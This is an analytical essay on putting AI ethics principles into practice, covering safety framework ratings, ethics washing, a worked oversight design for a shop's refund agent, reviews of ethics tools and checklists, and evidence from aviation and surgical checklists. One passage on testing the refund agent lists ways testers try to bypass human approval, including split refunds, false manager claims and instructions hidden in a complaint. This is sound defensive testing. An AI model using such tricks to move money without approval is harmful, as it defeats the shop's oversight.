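*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria each. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements. The criteria come from established risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the grounds that people may expect the same level of assurance from AI companies. This is a demanding standard for frameworks that are only a few years old. The scores are also based on what companies have written, so a developer could improve its score through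 better drafting alone, or score badly despite careful work that it never described.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, rates AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains for the Summer 2026 edition, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The domains include transparency and governance as well as safety frameworks. Anthropic led in five of the six and came first overall. But the industry did badly on existential safety, the prevention of catastrophes that could destroy humanity. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) likewise reports that the industry is failing to combat such threats. A high rank may therefore mean only that a company is doing less badly than its competitors.

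The index also found that companies had reversed bans on military work and retreated from red lines (things they had promised never to do). Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), published in the same week, describes a third-party review that similarly found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A detailed framework is of limited use if the company can weaken it when it becomes inconvenient.

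Even a red line that a company keeps may constrain it less than readers expect. Krishan writes that the panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that even such a use would not violate its red lines because a human had made the final decision. A rule that a human must decide does not specify what that person has to check first. The instructions for coding agents have the same weakness, since most require approval and few require review.

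### Missing know-how or missing incentive?

The gap between principles and practice has two main explanations. Developers may not know how to act on a principle, or they may have too little reason to.

Much of the survey evidence supports the first explanation. Some practitioners struggled to interpret policies, and of the 86 surveyed, 86% agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were a challenge and 85% agreed that suitable benchmarks were lacking. However, these are the developers' own explanations, and it is easier to blame poor guidance than to admit that safety was a low priority. Some of the other complaints also concern incentives, since a company that considers safety work important can hire people to do it if it has the money.

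Other practitioners blame their employers. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who build, manage or govern AI systems. They described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection and did little to enforce ethical standards. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the model cards fit the same pattern. They give the most detail about the model's capabilities, and Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat them as marketing.

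The more serious accusation is *ethics washing*, which means advertising a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it. Outsiders can identify it by comparing a company's claims with its behaviour, without guessing its motives. The term does not cover a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics.

In March 2019, Google announced an advisory council to consider difficult cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The council would have had little means of changing a product, because its members were unpaid volunteers who would have met four times a year, and Google's research and development teams could have ignored their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days, following criticism of its membership.

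Many companies have a permanent ethics office instead, but this can be purely symbolic too. One way to tell is whether the office has power over other departments. According to one theory of power in organisations, it must deal with uncertainties that affect other departments, be hard to replace, and do work so central that closing it would quickly disrupt the company. If the shop appoints an ethics lead, the post is probably more than symbolic if the refund agent cannot launch without this person's approval and they have already sent back one design. If the ethics lead only comments at meetings and the engineers may ignore the comments, the post could disappear without affecting the product.

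This test may be too strict, since an adviser without formal power can still persuade an engineer to change a design. Power is also not enough, because a small office may reach only a few of a large company's projects, managers may skip its review when a deadline is close, and executives may even use it to hide misconduct. Offices tend to gain power when customers, regulators, investors or hard-to-replace staff put pressure on the company, so an office's power depends partly on the company's incentives.

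Public language is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Wilfley and colleagues found 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety" on OpenAI's website, and only seven used the word "ethics" or a variant in the text. An article on preventing harmful output could serve an ethical aim without using the word, so to tell whether this is ethics washing, an outsider would have to know what the company did with the research.

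The instructions for coding agents offer a better way to compare the two explanations, because the same developers wrote detailed rules on some subjects and none on others. They mostly wrote precise rules where a failure would hurt them, such as by losing work or leaking a password, which suggests that incentives matter a great deal. But incentives don't explain why developers also wrote many rules about accessibility, which mainly benefits end users. One likely reason is that accessibility has a published standard and automated tests, so a developer can simply require the agent to pass them. Discrimination has no such test, and a developer would first have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness.

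Both explanations therefore seem right, but for different developers. Small teams often lack staff, money and clear guidance, and a standard with a test would probably help them even if their incentives stayed the same. Missing know-how is a less convincing excuse for the largest companies. It may explain why none of them does well on existential safety, since nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable AI system, but it cannot easily explain why companies withdraw commitments they have already written down. A company may have good reasons to change a rule, such as bad design, but when several companies loosen their rules in the same direction, commercial and military demand is the more likely cause.

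## How is a principle turned into a development task?

Developers could write precise accessibility rules for their coding agents because somebody else had already turned accessibility into a standard with tests. For most other principles, a team has to do this work itself. An engineer can take the technical steps alone. Other steps are choices about whose interests count or how much risk to accept, so they need someone with the authority to choose who will also answer for the result. The table shows these steps for the refund agent and the shop's promise of human oversight.

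| Step | Result for the refund agent | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the principle for this system | A person approves large refunds before the money moves | Value choice, for a manager who answers for both losses and complaints |
| Write a requirement | Refunds above £200 need human approval | The figure is a value choice, but the exact wording is technical |
| Choose a control | Software holds the payment until a reviewer approves it | Mostly technical |
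| Set a test and a pass mark | 300 varied attempts to get round the approval, with no success | The test is technical, but the pass mark is a value choice |
| Name an owner | The head of payments, who can stop a release | Management decision |
| Fix a pause point | Before every release, and whenever the language model changes | Mostly technical |
| Keep the evidence | The test log, the software versions, and a note of who chose £200 and why | Technical, within the limits that privacy sets |

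### What counts as oversight?

*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) lists three established meanings of human oversight, taken from European Commission guidelines: a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. Roughly, a person in the loop takes part in each decision, a person on the loop watches the system and can step in, and a person in command decides whether to use it at all. The shop decides to put a person in the loop only for refunds above £200, which that person must approve. It leaves the rest to the agent, because it would gain little from having someone approve a £6 refund for a phone case.

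This interpretation mostly protects the shop, which loses money when the agent pays a false claim. If the agent refuses a customer's honest £150 claim, no person reviews the refusal, even though the shop promised oversight to its customers. The shop could let such customers appeal to a person. An engineer can estimate what appeals would cost but isn't entitled to decide whether the promise covers them.

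The £200 threshold is also a value choice, although it depends partly on facts. Suppose the shop has one reviewer, who works eight hours a day, and 40 requests a day exceed £200. The reviewer can spend twelve minutes on each. If a £50 threshold raised the number to 480, the reviewer would have one minute for each. A person would review more refunds under the lower threshold, but the result might be less oversight.

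The result also depends on who interprets the principle. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, ran eleven training sessions in which 432 participants worked from an ethical concern to a practical measure. Lawyers quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness and safety. Technical experts sometimes concentrated on one problem and overlooked the rest. The observations are informal, and 250 of the participants were engineering students at one event, but the observations suggest that an organization shouldn't leave the interpretation to its engineers alone.

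### From the requirement to a control

An agent could comply with the rule "Refunds above £200 need human approval" and still pay £300 without approval, in two instalments of £150. A better rule is that refunds on one order never total more than £200 unless a reviewer has approved the payment that takes them over the limit. Anyone with access to the payment records can check this. A customer could still collect £190 on each of five orders, so the shop may also want a limit per customer.

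Telling the language model to ask for approval would be as unreliable as the written instructions for coding agents, so the shop puts conventional software between the agent and the payment service. The software adds up earlier refunds on the order, holds any payment that would exceed the limit, and releases it only when the reviewer approves it through a login the agent cannot use. Choosing the control is a technical matter, but a manager should decide how much of the conversation the reviewer sees.

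### A test with a pass mark

To test the control, the shop's engineers play customers who try to get more than £200 without approval. They might ask for several small refunds, claim that a manager has already agreed, write in another language or hide instructions to the agent in a complaint. The test fails if money leaves a dummy payment service without a reviewer's approval. The control passes if this doesn't happen in 300 attempts.

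The *rule of three* converts this result into a limit on the failure rate. Call the chance of failure on a single attempt p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean run very unlikely. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

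n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, the shop would see no successes in 300 attempts no more than about 5% of the time.

The owner must decide whether 1% is good enough. With 40 large requests a day, a 1% failure rate would let through about twelve unapproved refunds a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts without a failure. The shop must also decide in advance what happens after a failure. One failure in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6%. Rerunning the test until it passes makes the pass mark almost meaningless, because a system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each run and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

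The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real customers will do. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one attempt than to 300. Fraudsters will look for whatever the testers missed and repeat it, so their success rate could be far above 1%. If the control is conventional software, a flaw may make it fail every time under one rare condition and never otherwise. Engineers should test such software directly on awkward cases, such as a refund of exactly £200 or two requests that arrive at the same moment.

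### Does the reviewer read the cases?

The test shows that the software waits for an approval, but it doesn't measure how the reviewer reaches one. The result would be the same if the reviewer clicked "approve" after two seconds every time, or read every case carefully and decided badly.

One of Prégent and Grinbaum's training exercises has the same weakness. A fictional self-driving taxi leaves an airport with a passenger's suitcase and medication still in the boot. A remote operator can see the car leaving but doesn't send it back, because the area is highly regulated. The taxi company had human oversight, but the passenger still waited two days for the suitcase.

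The shop therefore needs a second requirement for the reviewer's work. It could mix fake claims that should be refused into the queue and count how many the reviewer approves. If the reviewer refuses all 30 of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the reviewer misses no more than about 10% of such claims. That is a weak guarantee, but a log of approvals puts no limit on the error rate. Neither test covers refunds below £200 or customers the agent turned away.

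The remaining steps make sure that somebody acts on the results. The owner needs the power to stop a release, because otherwise they can only advise. The pause point has to recur because the company behind the language model may replace the model with a new version that responds differently to the same tricks. Morley and colleagues warn more generally that a team may write a principle into the business case but lose it during coding, before the system goes live. Recording the reason for the £200 limit also helps whoever later decides whether to change it.

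### What the ready-made formats leave undone

The shop can use material that several organisations have published to help with this work. Most of it covers only some of the steps, and the team has to work out the rest.

The most familiar way to turn a principle into a development task is a list of questions. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Commission's expert group published in 2020, lets organisations assess themselves against seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight. Prégent and Grinbaum built a shorter checklist on the same seven. One of its questions is whether human supervisors can intervene in or override the system's outputs. An organisation could truthfully answer "yes" even if its reviewer approved everything. Prégent and Grinbaum intend their list only to help people who don't know where to begin, and it seems well suited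 to that.

An ethical user story follows a format that many software teams already use for their tasks. It states who wants something and why, for example: "As a customer, I want a person to look at my claim if the agent refuses it, so that a mistake doesn't cost me my money." This story covers the refused customers whom the £200 rule leaves out, and it fits into the team's ordinary list of work. But the team must still decide what counts as fulfilling it, and nobody will write a story for customers they haven't thought of.

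Pattern catalogues start with solutions instead. A pattern usually describes a recurring problem, a way to solve it and the drawbacks. Prégent and Grinbaum's *Portfolio of Measures* is a simpler catalogue, with 18 measures for oversight alone. One is that people can pause, override or reverse automated decisions. Another is that people actively review or challenge the system's outputs. The 300 attempts cannot show whether they do, and the portfolio doesn't include a test for it. Participants in the training sessions tended to choose dozens of measures, so the trainers set a limit of about eight to make them prioritise.

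The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, is closer to a task list, with requirements grouped under 17 goals. For example, teams must identify the people responsible for overseeing a system and evaluate whether they can do the job. Under this requirement, the shop would have to consider whether its reviewer is able to oversee the system. Because the standard is a general document, it leaves choices such as the £200 limit to the team. Microsoft also wrote it for its own staff, who have managers and specialists to enforce it, while a small shop would have to supply these itself.

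The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook to accompany its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The playbook suggests actions under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations can follow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. This makes the playbook adaptable, but an organisation could follow only the easy suggestions.

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* is for companies that train models, such as the shop's supplier. A company selects its type of model and release on the website, which then displays a matching list of "baseline" and "recommended" practices. For specialised models with open access, one baseline practice is to set up internal evaluations that include fairness testing, but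 the guidance sets no pass mark. A labour item, which says the company should pay data workers more than the local living wage, is much easier to check. The guidance leaves the risks of particular uses to developers further down the chain, so it would not settle any questions about refunds.

| Format | Main help for the shop | Main work left to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Question list, such as ALTAI | Topics to consider | Deciding what answer is good enough |
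| Ethical user story | A need, from one person's point of view | The control, the test and the missing points of view |
| Pattern or measure catalogue | Possible controls | Choosing among them and testing them |
| Microsoft's standard | Duties for a team | Limits, pass marks and enforcement |
| NIST playbook | Suggested actions | Deciding which to take and when they are complete |
| Partnership on AI's guidance | Some idea of what to expect from the model's developer | Everything specific to refunds |

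None of these formats could have supplied the £200 limit or the 1% failure rate, because both depend on the shop's customers, staff and losses. The harmonised standards that European bodies are writing for the AI Act cannot supply limits this specific either. But a format could make the gap more visible, for instance with an empty field for the pass mark and another for the name of the person who chose it.

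### Do the tools work?

In the first large inventory of such tools, Morley and colleagues reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools they found by five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. The tools were concentrated on explaining a model's outputs during testing, partly because explanation looked like a problem that mathematics could solve. Almost none covered deployment. Few tools helped developers assess effects on individuals, and fewer still covered effects on society.

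Morley and colleagues judged that the vast majority of the tools were not actionable because they came with little help on how to use them. Even open-source code often had little documentation and required considerable skill. Some tools could also produce the right kind of output without serving the principle. For example, a *counterfactual explanation* tells people what would have changed a decision. A lender that had rejected an applicant because of her gender could truthfully tell her that a much higher income would have got her the mortgage, without mentioning the real reason.

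The inventory dates from 2019 and left out tools for single industries and tools that companies kept private. There are many more tools now. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) reports that a catalogue kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) listed 703 in March 2024. The paper covers 17 earlier reviews of tools for AI in general or in health care, and shows that the gaps had changed little. Tools for design and development were still common, while tools for monitoring a system in use were scarce. The reviews used more than 46 terms for the tools and rarely defined them, so the same kind of tool could be called a "framework" in one review and a "guideline" in another.

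There was even less evidence that the tools work. One of the 17 reviews found no report of a formal development method for most tools, and no account of how the makers of any tool had ensured its validity or reliability. Another found that fewer than a third of tools directly addressed how to evaluate whether an organisation had put them into practice successfully. Kijewski and colleagues conclude that little is known about whether these tools do what their makers claim. They searched in the first half of 2023, and a review of reviews always lags behind the newest tools.

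When researchers do evaluate a tool, they usually study whether people can use it. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about evaluations of 27 tools. Most described small usability studies outside real development work. Few assessed whether a tool was *effective*, meaning that using it changed how people develop AI in the intended way. A checklist that takes five minutes could do well on usability without changing how anyone develops AI.

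More recent work has not closed this gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practice published up to August 2025. It found that companies had adopted toolkits and guidelines more widely, but that these still fitted poorly with particular products and ways of working. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies included a controlled experiment. So there is plenty of evidence about practitioners' opinions of the tools, but very little about the tools' effects. The tools may still work, but given how little evidence there is, the shop should choose a format because it helps with a particular step, and then test the result itself.

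### Designing a fairness checklist with its users

Madaio and colleagues still give the most detailed account of how to design an AI checklist. They wanted developers to take part because pilots and surgeons had misused or ignored checklists they had not helped design. The 48 participants worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. They included 15 product or programme managers and 13 data scientists or machine learning engineers, as well as designers, software engineers and consultants.

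The researchers began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes about how teams dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of them worked with colleagues on a first draft, based on existing lists and research. The researchers then held two rounds of 90-minute workshops with 38 people, some of whom they had already interviewed.

In the first round, 19 people attended eight workshops. They attached notes to items they wanted to change and coloured dots to those that would be especially easy or difficult. The researchers revised the draft and drew storyboards that showed a company introducing the checklist well or badly. In the second round, 21 people attended 19 workshops, where they commented on the new draft and the storyboards and sketched their own ideal version. The researchers then revised the draft again.

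The final checklist has six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. Many earlier lists had a section for each principle, which left teams to work out when to apply each one. Participants felt strongly that a checklist must fit the way they already worked, so each stage has suggested pause points at meetings that many teams hold anyway, such as design reviews or discussions about whether to launch.

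The items are prompts for discussion. At the first stage, a team considers whether the system should exist and who would gain or lose power from it. Later, the team defines its own fairness criteria and how far the system may deviate from them. If the team cannot reduce a harm, it should record why and consider abandoning the project. These items might lead someone working on the refund agent to ask how it treats customers who write poor English, but they don't specify which measure of fairness to use or what gap between groups to accept.

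The checklist gives a team good guidance on how to interpret fairness and when to pause, but the team has to set the requirements and pass marks itself. This is reasonable because many definitions of fairness conflict. However, the people who want to launch the product may then also decide how fair it has to be.

Two parts of the list looked especially hard to carry out. Most participants agreed that they should consult the people a system affects, but said they lacked the resources or the methods. After a launch, teams tracked revenue, speed or user numbers but generally not fairness, even if they had checked it beforehand. Morley and colleagues had found similar gaps in the available tools, so adding checklist items alone will probably not fill them.

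### The big red button and the fear of gaming

Several participants wanted a checklist to work like the "big red button" in software security, which lets people stop a release. Without a formal process, fairness depended on individuals who were willing to raise it. One described being an "annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried about their careers. If a checklist requires the whole team to discuss possible harms before launch, nobody has to delay the launch on their own initiative.

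But a checklist doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. One participant recalled that an accessibility checklist had made it clear what to look for, yet teams still shipped products with known problems for a while before they began holding them back. Participants thought fairness would need similar support from senior management. The button therefore works only if its owner has the authority to stop a release, and in many companies someone would have to grant that authority first.

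Participants also feared that teams would game a checklist. One pointed out that teams could easily meet any numerical target on it without making anything fairer. Another said that companies reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing. Participants also worried more broadly about procedural compliance, in which people complete each item superficially and conclude that the system is fair. One had seen this with security checklists, whose users ticked everything off and wrongly thought they were safe.

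Yet some participants also wanted fairness included in the figures companies use to judge managers, because executives pay attention to those. One suggested a quarterly report that rated each manager green, yellow or red. These two wishes conflict, since managers have the most reason to manipulate the figures that executives watch. Madaio and colleagues left numerical thresholds out of their list. A number is less risky for the refund limit, because the count of unapproved payments is very close to what the shop cares about, while a fairness score is a much poorer substitute for fairness. In both cases, it would help if someone with no stake in the launch date set the pass mark.

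The study shows what practitioners wanted and feared, but not whether the checklist makes products fairer. Participants reacted to drafts and storyboards, and no team had used the finished checklist on a product. The researchers recruited mainly through online posts and personal contacts, so people who already cared about fairness were probably more likely to volunteer. The study appeared in 2020, before chat assistants and AI agents became common products.

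Research publishing offers some evidence that the fear of procedural compliance is justified. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers accepted at a large language technology conference in 2025. Each checklist had 23 questions, on subjects such as risks, privacy and the payment of participants. Authors who answered "no" to a question often had to explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations were poor, usually because they were very short or empty. Answers contradicted each other in 6% of the checklists, and 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work.

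Some of the short answers may have been adequate, because a few words can be enough if a question barely applies. Authors also fill in this list after the research, while the fairness checklist begins before anyone has built anything. But the incentive to tick boxes is similar. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted and some authors gave the same answer to every question. Better papers may simply earn more "yes" answers, but an author who notices the pattern still has a reason to answer "yes" regardless of the work.

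Critics and defenders of these tools agree that ticking boxes is not enough. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* argues that most toolkits treat ethics too reductively to bring about much change. In *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*, Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) respond to similar criticism by saying that a checklist provides structure but cannot replace ethical reflection. They want users to pick out the most relevant concerns instead of working through every item. That is good advice for a training session with a facilitator who can question weak answers. A product team usually has no such person, so its completed checklist needs to be reviewed by someone with the authority to send it back.

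Jinnath and Zhao propose a minimum word count for explanations. This would get rid of the empty boxes, but people writing the explanations who don't want to think about risks could fill them with padding, which takes almost no effort now that language models can write it. The shop would do better to have the head of payments pick one item at each release and ask to see the evidence for it.

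## How well do checklists work where they have been tested?

Nobody has measured whether a fairness checklist makes AI products fairer, but pilots, surgeons and software engineers have used checklists for decades, and researchers have tested some of those checklists. The best-known success story comes from aviation, but the evidence from medicine is much better.

### The bomber that crashed with its controls locked

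On 30 October 1935, the prototype of Boeing's B-17 bomber, the Model 299, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed. Two of the five men on board died. The investigating board, whose findings appear in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), blamed a lock that keeps the tail's control surfaces from moving while the plane is on the ground. The lock was still engaged, so the pilot could not lower the nose. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), the Army Air Corps attributed the accident to the limits of human memory and responded with checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing.

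The crash is weaker evidence for checklists than this story suggests. The board gave three possible reasons for the locked controls: nobody had tried to unlock them, the pilot had pressed the handle only partway, or the lock had jammed. Forgetting seems the most likely, because a surviving pilot says in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* that neither pilot had unlocked the controls. But nobody compared crews who had the new checklists with crews who did not. The idea was also older than the crash, since a British squadron had written something close to a modern checklist in 1918.

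The design of the lock also contributed. The board thought it improbable that any pilot would notice the problem before it was too late. In its highest position, the lock would have kept the pilot out of the seat until it was released. A lock that always blocked the seat would have made forgetting to release it nearly impossible, with or without a checklist.

### How pilots stopped reading their checklists

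By the 1980s, American airlines had to provide checklists and their crews had to follow them, yet investigators listed misuse of a checklist among the probable causes of three American accidents within 15 months. In two of them, the crews took off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that add lift at low speed.

The two crews made different mistakes. On Northwest Airlines Flight 255, new weather information and a check of runway data interrupted the pilots around the time crews usually went through the taxi checklist. By the time they had finished, the aircraft had passed the places that normally reminded pilots to start the checklist. On Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, the crew read out the flaps item, but the first officer gave the correct reply less than a second later, which left almost no time to look at the flaps.

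Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, investigated how this could happen. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline without telling them the specific purpose. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports.

At night, some pilots recited the checklist from memory instead of turning on a light to read the card. Others called out several items at once and got the replies together, or replied without looking at the control. With long checklists, pilots tended to set a switch as they read its item instead of setting it beforehand and then checking it. This saved time but left them one chance to get the switch right instead of two. Nearly all the pilots interviewed said the checklist often became an automatic routine. Degani and Wiener describe these habits but don't measure how common they were.

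A paper checklist also doesn't mark where an interrupted crew stopped. Degani and Wiener cite estimates that nuclear power plant operators miss about 1% of items on a list without tick boxes and 0.3% on a list with them. If errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one item on a 20-item list is about 18% without tick boxes (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 6% with them (1 − 0.997²⁰).

Their 16 design guidelines address many of these problems. For example:

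- The reply should give the actual setting, such as a speed, instead of "set" or "checked".
- The most critical items should come near the beginning, before an interruption is likely.
- Designers should divide a long checklist into shorter ones.
- The last item should be an announcement that the checklist is complete.
- Crews should finish the taxi checklist as far from the runway as possible.

These guidelines seem sensible, but they come from observation, and Degani and Wiener did not test whether crews with redesigned checklists made fewer mistakes. Some guidelines also conflict, since putting critical items first may break the order of the controls in the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes a related dispute about length. A checklist meant to verify that the aircraft is ready should include every item, but one that allows for human limits has to leave some out.

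Degani and Wiener did not expect better checklist design to be enough. Airlines wanted punctual departures, and crews in a hurry skipped items. Checklists can also distract crews. In an earlier study of 169 reports of distracted airline crews, 22 of the distractions came from checklists. If a captain decides not to use the checklist, nobody else in the cockpit can force them to.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

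Hospitals can count infections and deaths, so medicine is a better place to find out whether a checklist changes outcomes. Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein, which can let bacteria into the blood. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006), Pronovost, Needham and colleagues studied a programme to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The programme promoted five practices supported by earlier research. NEJM Clinician lists them as hand washing, full-barrier precautions such as sterile gowns and drapes, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing catheters that patients no longer need.

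The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the study, reports the results in *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. AHRQ calls this a 66% reduction, although 1.4 is 82% lower than 7.7. The 66% figure comes from the researchers' statistical model and is safer to quote.

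The checklist was only one part of the programme, although people often credit it with these results. Staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Units kept the supplies together on a cart, discussed every day whether each catheter could come out, and regularly received their own infection figures. The study cannot separate the effects of these measures.

The Michigan study also had no comparison group, so infections might have fallen anyway. *Matching Michigan* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) reported that infections in adult units fell by about 60% during a later programme in England, but units that had not yet joined were improving too. The Michigan programme probably reduced infections, though perhaps by less than the recorded drop.

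### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. It has three pause points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others require people to talk to each other, such as when everyone in the room gives their name and role before the first cut and the surgeon describes any critical steps.

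Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a surgical safety checklist. The rate of major complications fell by more than a third, and the death rate fell by nearly half. Many other hospitals soon adopted the checklist. Ontario decided to publish how often each of its hospitals used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found no significant change in complications or deaths after 101 of those hospitals introduced checklists.

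A randomised trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, followed in 2015. It used a *stepped wedge* design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment but in random order. The groups were five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals. If outcomes had been improving for some other reason, the specialties still waiting for the checklist should have improved too.

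| Study | Comparison | Patients or operations | Major or recorded complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 7,688 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 215,711 | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | Random starting order, 2 hospitals | 4,475 | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) |

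The complication rates are not directly comparable across studies because the researchers counted complications differently. Haynes and colleagues had trained staff follow each patient, while the Ontario study and the third study relied on codes in hospital records. But each study used the same method before and after the checklist was introduced, so the large difference between Ontario's results and those of the other two still needs an explanation.

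### Why the surgical studies disagree

Haynes and colleagues compared surgical results before and after the checklist was introduced, so their study cannot rule out a general improvement as the cause. However, it lasted less than a year, which is a short time for a general trend to produce such a large change. The Ontario study had the same design, and since surgical results tend to improve over time, a general trend should have made the checklist look better there too.

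The eight hospitals, unlike Ontario's, had also agreed to take part in a study, with a local leader and the support of management. People often work more carefully when they know that someone is measuring their results, which is called the *Hawthorne effect*. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell significantly whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but this is only partly reassuring because the staff knew about the study either way.

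The results for individual hospitals also raise doubts about how the checklist worked. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether staff took six basic safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. At one hospital, staff took all six for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, but so could the Hawthorne effect or chance. At another hospital, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because there were fewer wound infections. The cause is clearer there because the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%.

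A second explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these were self-reported figures that the province made public. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape responded in a commentary, reprinted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, that such figures were not believable. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations.

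A rough calculation shows how much incomplete use could explain. Suppose the checklist reduces complications by 36% when a team really uses it, as the average in the eight hospitals suggests, and has no effect otherwise. The confidence interval in the Ontario study includes an overall reduction of up to about 10%, so teams there would have really used the checklist in at most about 28% of operations (10 ÷ 36), even less than in the Dutch hospital. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the true effect is also smaller than 36%, at least in hospitals that already follow most of the steps.

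At the Dutch hospital, patients were much less likely to die than before the checklist was introduced if their teams had completed it, but not if their teams had completed only part of it. Full completion may not explain all of this difference, because teams may skip the checklist when a patient is bleeding badly and needs surgery at once, and those patients are more likely to die whether or not the team completes it.

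Training is a third explanation for the disagreement. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 had some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list that covered care from before the operation until discharge. This weakens the case for the checklist itself, because if a hospital benefits only after training its teams to speak up, most of the benefit may come from the training.

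Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because about 61% went home the same day and a fifth had eye operations. But even among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either. The confidence interval for all patients runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The study is good evidence against a near-halving of deaths, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter across a province.

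The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the surgical checklist can work. Introducing the checklist in random order controls for general trends much better than a simple before-and-after comparison does. However, staff knew when they had started to use the checklist, the trial covered only two hospitals, and the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. A follow-up analysis, *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality* (2019), linked full use of all three parts to fewer infections and to more patients receiving antibiotics before the first cut. This supports the idea that a checklist works by making people take steps already known to help.

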